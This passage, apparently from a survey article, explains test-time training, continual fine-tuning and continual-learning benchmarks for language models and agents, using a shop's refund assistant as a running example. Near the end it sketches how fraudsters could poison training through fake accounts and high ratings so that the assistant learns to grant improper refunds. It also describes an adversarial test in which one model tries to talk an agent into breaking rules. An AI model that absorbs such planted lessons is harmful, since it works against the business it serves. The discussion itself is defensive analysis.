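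The best routine took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 processor, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. TTT-Discover also improved the upper bound in a number theory problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. But it did not beat the best human entries on a second processor routine, and it fell short of the bound that Google's AlphaEvolve had found on one mathematical inequality.

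The researchers also ran the H100 problem with parts of the method switched off. These runs show how much the weight updates contributed:

| Weight updates | Reuse of stored attempts | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Without stored attempts to build on, changing the weights made almost no difference. Reusing attempts, which a frozen model can also do, produced most of the improvement. Weight updates then cut the time by another 42%, which beat the best human entry. On the Erdős problem, 25,600 independent attempts by the frozen model were enough to beat AlphaEvolve's bound, but not TTT-Discover's.

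This is some evidence for Byrnes's view that continued learning requires weight changes. Byrnes doubted that models in a closed loop could teach themselves useful new concepts, but TTT-Discover gets its timings from outside the model, so its loop is not closed. The method is also limited by the quality of its score. It improved results on a benchmark for removing noise from genetic data, but Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the result, warned that such gains may not lead to better biological insights.

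*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a successor that reduces the cost by training only a small model, which proposes high-level changes. The much larger model that writes the solutions is not changed.

### Reading a long text into the weights

A text can serve as its own exercise, since each next token is the answer to a prediction. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use this for very long inputs. Ordinary attention compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Their model attends only to the last 8,000 tokens or so. After each batch of *b* tokens, about 1,000 in practice, it updates some of its weights *W*:

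*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − (η / *b*) Σₜ ∇ℓₜ(*W*ᵢ₋₁)

where ℓₜ is the error in predicting token *t* and the sum runs over the batch. Anything older than the attention window influences the model mainly through these weights. To protect what the model learned in training, the updates change only the last quarter of its layers, and each of those layers also has a part that stays fixed.

The model needs to be trained for such updates. In a small demonstration, updating a conventionally trained network this way helped only a little, so the researchers simulated the updates during training and looked for starting weights that would predict well after updating. The model's ability to learn from a text is therefore a product of selection, like the fruit flies' ability to learn from odour.

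At three billion parameters and with an input of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention and read the input 2.7 times as fast. Some of its advantage in prediction was already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. It found a pass key hidden in the text only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the model with full attention.

The attention window covers about 6% of a text of that length, so a randomly placed key falls inside it about 6% of the time. The window covers 12.5% of a 64,000-token text, and the model found the key 13% of the time. At 32,000 tokens the figures were 25% and 24%, and at 16,000 tokens they were 50% and 46%. The model apparently succeeded only when it could still attend to the key, so the weight updates had preserved almost nothing of that isolated string. An AI shop assistant built this way might pick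 up the style of a year's correspondence but lose a customer's order number.

### When the majority is wrong

If there are no examples and no scoring program, the model can supply its own labels. In the method of Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, the model answers each question 64 times and the most common answer *y*\* becomes the label. An answer *y* earns a reward *r* of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not. Training then raises the expected reward:

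θ ← θ + η ∇E[*r*(*y*, *y*\*)]

On the problems of AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% without giving the model any correct answers. Training can also take a model beyond the accuracy of its original votes, because the votes improve as the model does. In an experiment with a smaller model, average accuracy after training was over 20 points higher than the accuracy of the original model's votes.

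Early in the AIME training, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct because the wrong answers were scattered. Suppose the right answer is 7, but three of ten attempts give 4 and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The label is then 4, which is wrong, but the other seven attempts still correctly get a reward of 0, so only three of the ten rewards are wrong.

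A yes-or-no question removes this protection. If the label is wrong, every right answer earns 0 and every wrong answer earns 1. Let *p* be the chance that a single answer is right. With five independent answers, the majority is right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

where the terms cover three, four and five right answers. The formula gives the figures from the previous section: about 68% for *p* = 0.6 and 32% for *p* = 0.4.

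Suppose for simplicity that each round of training raises or lowers the accuracy of single answers to that of the previous majority vote. A question that starts at 60% then rises to 68%, 81% and 95% over three rounds, while one that starts at 40% falls to 32%, 19% and 5%. Average accuracy can hide this decline. If 70 out of 100 questions start at 60% and the other 30 start at 40%, the average rises from 54% towards 70%, but the model now gives the same wrong answer almost every time on those 30 questions. Before training, its answers to them were divided, which would at least have signalled doubt.

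The results on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, may partly reflect this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and the other models mostly gained much less than they did in mathematics. The models may also have lacked the relevant knowledge, since voting cannot supply facts that a model never learned.

Collecting more votes makes the problem worse. With 65 answers and *p* = 0.4, the majority is right only about 5% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors. A small sample may miss the answer the model would give most often, and more samples reduce that error. But the most frequent answer may be wrong, and the paper concludes that this error generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. Its method therefore deals only with the effects of small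 samples.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong. This would exclude a 60–40 split, but it would still reward a mistake the model makes every time, such as the shop's old refund window. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the system check answers with tools, so a popular but false answer can lose its reward. Tool checking is more promising where a suitable tool exists, because the tool's result doesn't depend on how often the model repeats an answer.

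### Agents that train on their own behaviour

If a system keeps its updates, errors can build up over time. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that train while they work. Every five steps, the agent trained on text from the current task, either its latest reasoning and action, the latest observation, or a summary of its progress. The updated agent then produced more text for later training. An agent that was stuck would train on its own repetitions, which made it more likely to keep repeating itself.

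The researchers measured the effect in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, with a limit of 50 steps each. In failed attempts, the training text became repetitive early on. The updates also moved the model's predictions far from those of the original model, with the KL divergence between the two (zero when they are identical) rising above 2.

To limit this, the researchers gave each token in the training text a weight of about 1/(1 + *f*), where *f* is how often its three-token phrase has appeared in earlier updates. A phrase that has already appeared three times counts about a quarter as much as a new one. With these weights, the divergence stayed below 0.5.

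The agents' results also improved, though modestly. Qwen3.5-9B completed 50.7% of the household tasks without training, 53.1% with unweighted training on its own text, and 55.7% with weighted training. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, the larger Qwen3.5-27B improved from 57.8% to 62.7%. Qwen3.5-4B completed only 1.9% of the household tasks without training and at most 5.5% with it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method mainly keeps an agent from losing track of a long task and doesn't teach it new abilities.

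Their system also deletes the adapter after every task, so an error cannot spread to the next one, but useful lessons are lost too. Tandon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned from a video of its workstation and improved much more without the resets. Consecutive frames of such a video have a lot in common, which may not be true of two customers' problems. Earlier methods for image classifiers compromise between keeping everything and deleting everything. EATA selects which inputs to learn from, and CoTTA restores weights to their earlier values.

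A system can also update less often. Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, have a model write stories in segments and train it on safe texts only when a segment's bias score crosses a threshold. If the size of each update is limited, their bound on the squared distance from the starting weights grows with the square of the number of updates, so making two updates instead of ten lowers the bound by a factor of 25. However, a biased passage triggers no correction if the scorer misses it.

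### Compared with in-context learning

In-context learning takes effect at the next token and needs no computation beyond reading the extra text. Training also has to run backwards through the network, which takes more time and memory. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar, 2026) reports that a gradient-based method needed 22.0 GB of memory to adapt GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, against 11.3 GB for simply running the model. The household agents took 1.9 times as long with training as without it, even though separate processors did the training in the background. A simpler version that did one thing at a time took 12.7 times as long. TTT-Discover's $500 may be a good price for improving a routine that will run millions of times, but it is too much to spend on a refund enquiry.

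An adapter takes up no space in the input and keeps working until the system deletes it. But people cannot read and correct an adapter the way they can a stored note. The system also has to keep a separate adapter for each task or customer, or one customer's problem will affect another customer's answers.

Two of the experiments gave both methods the same information, and training did better in both. On BIG-Bench Hard, training scored 57.8% and the other method scored 50.5%. On the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B completed 54.3% when it trained on summaries of its progress, but 49.3% when the same summaries were in its input, slightly less than with no summaries at all. Both experiments used fairly small models. The strongest current models make much better use of their input, so training may have a smaller advantage for them.

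The choice between the methods also depends on what is new. A new fact, such as the 14-day window, belongs in the input, where the model can look up the exact number. Training is more useful when the model has the relevant information but can't yet do the task well, as with the bracket patterns or the processor routine, and when examples or a score can guide it. Neither method can reveal an unannounced policy change without evidence from outside the model, such as the consequences of a wrong answer.

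## Continual fine-tuning: lasting changes to the weights

Continual fine-tuning keeps each update, so the system doesn't have to learn the same skill again for the next customer, as it would if it deleted its adapter after every job. But mistakes in the update also last, and each new update can damage what the system learned from earlier ones.

### From a conversation to a new release

Suppose the shop's developer wants the assistant to handle complaints about damaged parcels better. The harness records conversations and any evidence of how they ended, such as a supervisor's correction. The developer filters these records, removing names, duplicates and conversations in which the assistant pleased a customer by breaking the refund policy. Training on the rest produces new weights or an adapter. The developer tests the result on new parcel complaints and on everything the assistant could already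 do, such as order lookups and exchanges. If the new version passes, the developer replaces the old one with it, perhaps for a few customers first.

Some systems run this cycle while they work. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail. Only the monitor's last stage, which turns internal signals into a risk score, keeps learning after deployment. The updated monitor ranked failures better than a frozen one on four of five simulated test suites, though the evidence on the main suite was borderline. Such an update applies to one deployed system and can take effect quickly.

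Periodic retraining produces a new version for many users or machines. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes software that checks each factory once a week. It retrains the model when predictions have worsened, when staff have replaced or serviced equipment, or when enough new data has come in. It trains several candidates, tests them on past data and advances only the best one.

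Each round of fine-tuning is a new round of selection. It moves E1, the environment that shaped the system, up to the recent past, but it still selects the candidate that did best under past conditions. It also happens after a delay. If the shop's developer retrains on the first of every month and the rules change on random days, training starts about two weeks after a rule change on average. According to *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), most deployed systems based on reinforcement learning do not learn during use until their performance drops and retraining becomes necessary.

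### How learning one task damages another

A model with two weights is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. Suppose it predicts how many documents a customer must supply to get a refund:

documents = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Here *x*₁ is 1 for every refund request, and *x*₂ is 1 only if the item was a gift. After training on ordinary refunds, which require one document, the weights are (1, 0) and the prediction is correct.

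The developer then trains the model only on gifts, which require three documents. The model initially predicts 1, which is 2 too low. Gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (2, 1). The prediction for gifts is now 3, which is correct, but the prediction for an ordinary refund has risen from the correct value of 1 to 2.

The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (1, 2) would have handled them. It forgot because the new data contained no ordinary refunds, and nothing else kept *w*₁ at 1.

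Larger networks have the same problem. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a network that learned to detect attacks on a boiler, then on two other parts of a plant. Its F1 score on the boiler (a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) fell from 1.000 to 0.821.

In language models, some of the loss may be easier to reverse than it looks. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on. It also describes "spurious forgetting", in which the model keeps the knowledge but no longer applies it to the old task. Freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this.

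### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, even if it still performs its old tasks perfectly. One cause is that some units stop responding to their input. A common type of unit outputs max(0, *x* − *b*). If *x* always lies between 0 and 1 and training has pushed *b* up to 2, the output is 0 for every input. A small change to *b* doesn't change the output, so gradient descent leaves *b* where it is and the unit stays off. A network with many such units has fewer left to learn with.

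In 2024 Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of problems, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early problem to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network without hidden layers. Resetting a small number of little-used units during training preserved the networks' ability to learn. It is unclear how soon a large language model would show a similar decline. Using a fresh adapter for each round of fine-tuning should help by supplying new weights, at least until the developer merges the adapters into the main model.

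### Rehearsing the old and protecting what matters

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. If the developer adds some ordinary refunds to the gifts, only the weights (1, 2) fit all the examples, so training reaches them. A small share of old data can be enough. Hou and colleagues cite experiments on models with up to ten billion parameters in which a little replay, combined with a suitable learning rate, kept the damage from training on new text close to negligible.

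Replaying all earlier examples with each new task greatly increases the amount of training. Learning ten tasks of 1,000 examples each in turn takes 10,000 examples without replay, but 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 with it. The developer also has to store the old data, which customers may not allow. Old data can also be wrong. If ordinary refunds start to require two documents, replaying the stored examples will keep training the model to ask for one.

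Another remedy leaves the data alone and makes some weights harder to change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

*L*(θ) = *L*_new(θ) + (λ / 2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

where θᵢ\* is the value of weight *i* after the old task, *F*ᵢ measures how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the refund model, *w*₂ had no effect on ordinary refunds, so its *F* is zero and it can move freely. The penalty holds *w*₁ near 1, and training on gifts again leads to (1, 2). But the same penalty gets in the way if the rule for ordinary refunds changes, because *w*₁ is then the weight that has to move.

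The nuclear plant experiment compared these remedies. Without any protection, the average forgetting score was 0.139, and EWC only lowered it to 0.135. A related penalty method reduced it to 0.005 but learned the last task poorly, with an F1 score of 0.795. Replay had a forgetting score of 0.009 and an average F1 of 0.957. Replay combined with EWC did best, with a forgetting score of 0.000 and an average F1 of 0.979.

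A developer can also train a separate adapter or other small module for each new task, which leaves the original weights intact. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) reports zero forgetting on a standard set of factory images for a detector whose main network stays frozen. But the system has to choose the right module each time. An adapter that adds (1, 1) to the refund model's weights fixes the model's answers on gifts, but if the adapter stays on for an ordinary refund, the model's answer again requires two documents. Small modules also have limited capacity.

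A low forgetting score can mean little by itself, because a system that has learned almost nothing has little to forget. Another detector in the same comparison seemed to improve on old tasks as it learned new ones, but its accuracy was close to chance.

### Updating a few slots out of a million

While an adapter is switched on, it changes the model's behaviour on every input. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to confine each update to the weights that a particular fact uses. They replaced part of one middle layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of one million slots, whose contents are trainable weights. Each token reads only 32 slots through each of four lookup heads.

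Updating every slot that a new fact touched still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore ranked the slots with a formula from document search:

score(*i*) = [*c*(*i*) / Σⱼ *c*(*j*)] × log[(|*B*| + 1) / (*b*ᵢ + 1)]

Here *c*(*i*) is how often the current batch reads slot *i*, |*B*| is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and *b*ᵢ is how many of those batches read the slot. With 1,000 ordinary batches, a slot read by 9 of them scores about 44 times as high as one read by 900, if the current batch reads both equally often. The system updates only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

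The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each in many paraphrases. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The F1 score dropped by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all weights, by 71% with a LoRA adapter and by 11% with sparse updates. The sparse updates taught the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

The differences are large, but the model was small, and it had its memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) tries to add such a layer to an existing model, which would make the method much more practical. A store of notes could also hold 1,000 trivia facts without risking any old ability. Sparse updates would be more valuable if they protected old abilities equally well while the model learned a skill that is hard to write down.

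### Training on the model's own answers

Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations trains a model to reproduce an expert's text word for word. Much of that text may be phrased in ways the model would not use, so training changes many weights unrelated to the lesson. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the model learn from its own answers instead.

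The same model plays two roles. As the student, it receives only the question *x* and writes an answer. As the teacher, it receives the question and an expert demonstration *c*, and gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer. Training reduces the difference between the two:

*L*(θ) = KL( π_θ(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *c*) )

where π stands for the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. Wherever student and teacher already agree, there is little to correct. The method thus turns in-context learning into a lasting change, because what the model could do with a demonstration in its input becomes what it does without one.

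This works only if the teacher is good. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% with one. The demonstration was a correct response to the same question, so the model could have copied it, but the researchers read 50 of its reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26 for the fine-tuned model.

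Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in sequence: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. The model kept each skill while learning the next when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on a skill fell soon after training moved on.

Another test covered new facts, using Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Some questions asked for the facts directly, while others were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

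| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Retrieval of the right article | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, especially on indirect questions. But a model with frozen weights and the right article in its input did slightly better than both. The test's retrieval system always found the right article, which a real one would not always do. Even so, the result gives developers little reason to train facts into the weights while a good document store is available.

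The method took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Because it depends on in-context learning, it worked better in larger models. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at three billion parameters, but four points better at seven billion and seven points better at 14 billion. Some forgetting remained. Student models also picked up odd patterns from the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

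Later work has qualified these results. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds, in a theoretical analysis, little difference between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning when a model learns a single task. By this analysis, the advantage of self-distillation is that the model retains more of what it had already learned. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method copies the teacher completely, the option that most favours new learning, and proposes stopping partway.

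Self-distillation is also limited by what the model can learn in context. If the model cannot make sense of a demonstration, the student learns nothing useful from the teacher. Byrnes's imagined model, which has linear algebra textbooks in its input but no prior knowledge of the subject, would be a poor teacher at first. It might improve over many rounds, since the teacher's weights follow the student's, but a sequence of three skills is too short to test that.

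### Deciding what to learn from

These methods start from demonstrations or facts that people have chosen. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a system that trains a model to write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes down what follows from it. SEAL trains an adapter on these statements for a copy of the model, which then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for the statements that led to the best answers. In the update rule, SEAL improves *U*, the procedure that turns experience into a change.

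Before any update, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%, while adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, which evidently taught the model to write better training material for itself, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly higher than with statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3%).

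SEAL also learned to choose the settings for test-time training on ARC puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had picked because the right settings were known to solve them. When the model was trained on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, because SEAL has no protection against forgetting. Each set of statements took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, and the reward requires questions with known answers, which a new policy document lacks.

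Many reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same problem, but a deployed agent has each customer conversation only once. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system to learn from these single attempts. While the agent keeps working, the system saves each run and its reward in a buffer, trains a LoRA adapter on random samples from the buffer, and loads the new adapter into the running model.

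In the test, an agent based on Qwen3-8B had to obey several complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, changing its tactics as the agent improved. The 100 scenarios were split into five groups of 20. The researchers saved a copy of the agent after each group and tested it on all five groups.

| Method | Success on groups not yet met | Loss on earlier groups (points) | Final success, all groups |
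|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| In-context learning | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| Best standard reinforcement learning | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The self-distillation here used written feedback on the run instead of a demonstration. The column for groups not yet met is the most informative, because memorising scenarios cannot explain those results. With one of the standard algorithms, keeping old runs in the buffer longer for reuse improved performance up to a limit of 25 updates. Beyond that, training became unstable because the runs came from a model that no longer resembled the current one.

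In-context learning was a weak baseline in this experiment. It did no better than no adaptation, and a stronger model would probably learn more from the same examples. The agent also had an automatic checker for whether it had obeyed the rules, which is rarely available in customer conversations. Fallah and colleagues describe the system as a prototype and tested it on only this one kind of task.

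### New products at Bosch

Conditions for continual fine-tuning are more favourable in factories. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied models that use sensor data to decide when machines need maintenance. The data came from the engineering company Bosch and covered 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to be updated for each new configuration, but many earlier configurations stayed in production, so a model that forgot them would have caused unnecessary or missed repairs. The machines generate too much data to store it all and retrain from scratch each time.

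The study combined continual learning with a method for making robust decisions under uncertainty, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, domain adaptation, online learning, and a separate model for each configuration. Indicators of maintenance cost were more than 40% lower than with these baselines. This figure compares methods and doesn't measure the change in Bosch's actual maintenance bill. It is still good evidence that preserving what a model has already learned is worth money in a real sequence of changes.

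These changes were relatively easy to handle, though. The 26th configuration will pose the same question as the first 25, each reading's configuration is known, and it will eventually become clear whether the machines needed repair. A shop assistant that suddenly has to negotiate with suppliers faces different inputs, different actions and a different measure of success, with no record of past negotiations to train on. Even within factories, benchmarks tend to leave out harder changes. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting product defects, lists new inspection hardware and shifting quality standards among the things it does not cover. A new quality standard changes what counts as a defect, so old labels become wrong and replaying them would do harm.

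### The case for learning that never stops

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that no amount of training before release will be enough. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent cannot store a complete model of it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that such an agent must continually decide what to keep and what to forget.

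Suppose a very small model can store only one number, its forecast of the shop's daily orders. The shop gets 10 orders a day for half the year and 30 for the other half. The best fixed forecast is 20, which is always off by 10, so its average squared error is 100. A model that replaces its forecast every week with the previous week's figure is off by 20 in two weeks of the year and correct in the other 50. Its average squared error is 2 × 400 / 52, or about 15. The second model is more accurate because it discards its old forecast each week.

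A larger model could store both numbers, look at the calendar and make no errors without further learning. But Javed and Sutton expect the big world hypothesis to hold even as computing power grows, partly because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* goes further and treats the agent as part of its environment, so the agent remains limited whatever its capacity. The attacker in the experiment by Fallah and colleagues is a simple example of a world that responds to the agent, since each improvement in the defence led to new attacks.

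The opposing view is the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that models trained on enough varied data converge on the same representation of reality. An agent with that representation might handle new situations without further training. Frozen models do well on unfamiliar games, which gives this view some support, though those games have short rules and never change.

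Even if the world is too big for a model to learn in full, the weights don't necessarily have to change. A frozen model could read the small model's forecast from a file every morning. The argument for lasting weight updates is strongest where written notes don't work, as with skills that are hard to describe or lessons too numerous to fit in the input.

### Why developers mostly freeze the weights

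The leading laboratories appear to change their models' weights in releases rather than continuously. Hou and colleagues describe deployed models as being revised in successive versions, and OpenAI's move from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra within a few months fits that description. Between releases, products rely on notes, retrieval and long inputs. The laboratories publish few details of their training, so outsiders cannot tell how much each version learns from its predecessor's work.

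Regressions are one reason for caution. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of causing serious damage that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 8% with four updates and about 65% with weekly updates. An update can also raise the average score while making the model much worse at handling rare requests, such as refunds on gifts. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that training on new tasks in sequence can weaken both a model's safety training and its general ability, so the tests have to cover far more than the new skill.

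Live updates leave few people and little time for testing. A developer who gives each of 1,000 shops its own continually changing adapter has 1,000 different systems to check. *InCLAD* warns that errors can build up in continual systems unless someone carefully monitors the changes in production. Restoring an earlier version after a failure also discards anything useful the system has learned since.

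Learning from users also lets users influence the weights. A group of fraudsters could open hundreds of accounts, insist that the manager allows refunds at any time, and give top ratings whenever the assistant agrees. If the developer trains on highly rated conversations, the assistant will learn to agree, and if shops share the model, it will agree in all of them. A false lesson in the weights is also much harder to find and remove than a false note. Checking conversations against the written policy before training would catch this fraud, but it would miss false lessons on subjects the policy doesn't mention. Many businesses also don't want a supplier to train a shared model on their confidential records, even when the data is honest.

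Training also requires extra hardware. The prototype by Fallah and colleagues used two high-end processors for a single eight-billion-parameter agent, one to run it and the other to train it. A bank with thousands of similar cases a day might accept that expense, but for a shop that changes its refund policy twice a year, editing the note is cheaper and takes effect at once.

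## Learning across long sequences of work in changing environments

A shop's AI assistant may handle thousands of conversations a year. Storing its experience is worthwhile only if earlier conversations help it handle later ones better. Most tests cannot detect this improvement because they start each task with no memory of the others and average the scores. Several tests from 2026 instead give agents a sequence of related tasks, and some also measure how well the same agents perform without their earlier experience.

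### Why a high score does not show learning

Suppose one assistant answers 85% of questions correctly in its first week and 85% a month later, while another improves from 40% to 55%. The first is the better assistant, but only the second shows any sign of learning, and its improvement may have come from easier questions.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, address both problems by running each system twice on the same tasks. In the stateful run, the system keeps its experience from one task to the next. In the stateless run, it starts every task afresh. The difference between the two scores is the gain. Whatever makes a task easy or hard for the system affects both scores, so it largely cancels out. To compare different systems and kinds of work, the researchers divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

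normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

If a system scores 0.55 with its experience and 0.40 without it, and the maximum score is 1, its normalised gain is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. The formula resembles the one for the share of the performance gap in the first section, but uses the maximum score instead of the score under training conditions.

The division can also mislead. An improvement of 0.15 counts as 0.25 for a system that starts at 0.40, but as 0.75 for one that starts at 0.80. Chance differences look large near the top of the scale, where a drop from 0.95 to 0.93 gives a normalised gain of −0.40. The measure therefore works best on tasks that a system does badly at first.

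### Six kinds of work with something to discover

To test learning across a sequence of tasks, Continual Learning Bench uses tasks that share a hidden structure, which a model cannot know from training but can work out from experience. Existing test questions would not be suitable. In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) gives the example of competition mathematics, where solving one problem need not help with the next. Two or three experts in each domain checked that the benchmark's tasks were realistic, that knowledge from early tasks would help with later ones, and that the improvement would be large enough to measure.

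The best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning, which simply keeps the whole history in the model's input. Its normalised gain was 25.4%, an average over six domains. The published totals give these figures for each domain:

| Domain | Length | What a system can learn | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates and price effects in three furniture stores | 71% |
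| Database questions | 40 questions | Names, formats and quirks of an unfamiliar database | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Software repair | 19 bug reports | Layout and test commands of two code repositories | 23% |
| Disease studies | 20 studies | Which traits predict survival of a fictional disease | 7% |
| Poker | 120 hands | Fixed habits of three types of opponent | 3% |

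Sales forecasting alone contributes nearly half of the average. Over the other five domains, the average gain is about 16%.

Radio monitoring tests memory most directly. A scan detects only the transmitters that are active at that moment, so a system without experience cannot report the silent ones. All twelve systems had a stateless total of about 19.8 out of a possible 90, whichever model they used. GPT-5.4 reached 46.2 with the full history in its input but gained only 0.02 with ACE, the playbook system described earlier, possibly because ACE stores strategies and warnings, whereas this task needs a list of frequencies.

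The researchers ran almost every stateful system five times, usually shuffling the tasks within each stage, but ran the stateless versions only once. Each figure after ± is half the width of a 95% confidence interval:

| Model | How it kept its experience | Normalised gain | Price of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
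| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex (one run) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

No dedicated memory system clearly beat the full history, although ACE cost more than three times as much with the same model. The uncertainty is too large to rank the leading systems. The figures differ slightly on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where Mem0 scores 22.4% and the full history 18.9%, both with GPT-5.4. Overall, the dedicated memory systems showed no reliable advantage on sequences of this length. Asawa describes the sequences as medium-length and doesn't expect plain in-context learning to be the eventual solution. A year of a shop's conversations would not fit in a model's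 input, so the shop would have to summarise or select them.

Gains are measured against a maximum that may be unreachable, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean that the system learned a quarter of what it could have. In the database domain, reaching the maximum requires answering every question without exploratory queries, but counting the rows in a table takes at least one. In sales forecasting, the maximum is a perfect forecast. Snorkel AI is still working on human baselines for some of the domains, and until these exist it is hard to say how much a capable person would gain.

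Experience sometimes hurt performance. Over 120 poker hands, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) when it played each hand afresh, but only 115 when it had its notes. But the same notepad produced the largest gain of any system in sales forecasting. A shop that tested whether notes helped its assistant with only one kind of work could therefore be wrong about another.

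### When the database changes halfway

The database domain includes concept drift, a change in the environment that makes earlier lessons wrong. An agent answers 40 questions about product reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer scores the fraction of the 15 queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. The researchers disguised the database, for instance by naming the table of electronics reviews "g2_reviews" and listing prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products. An agent that knows the right table and column can count verified purchases with one query and score 0.93, while an agent that needs three queries scores 0.80.

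Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best here, averaging 0.55 with its experience and 0.21 without it. The difference is too large to come from saving a query or two. For Sonnet 4.6 with the full history, Asawa and colleagues observed that the stateless score often fell to zero, so much of the benefit came from avoiding complete failures.

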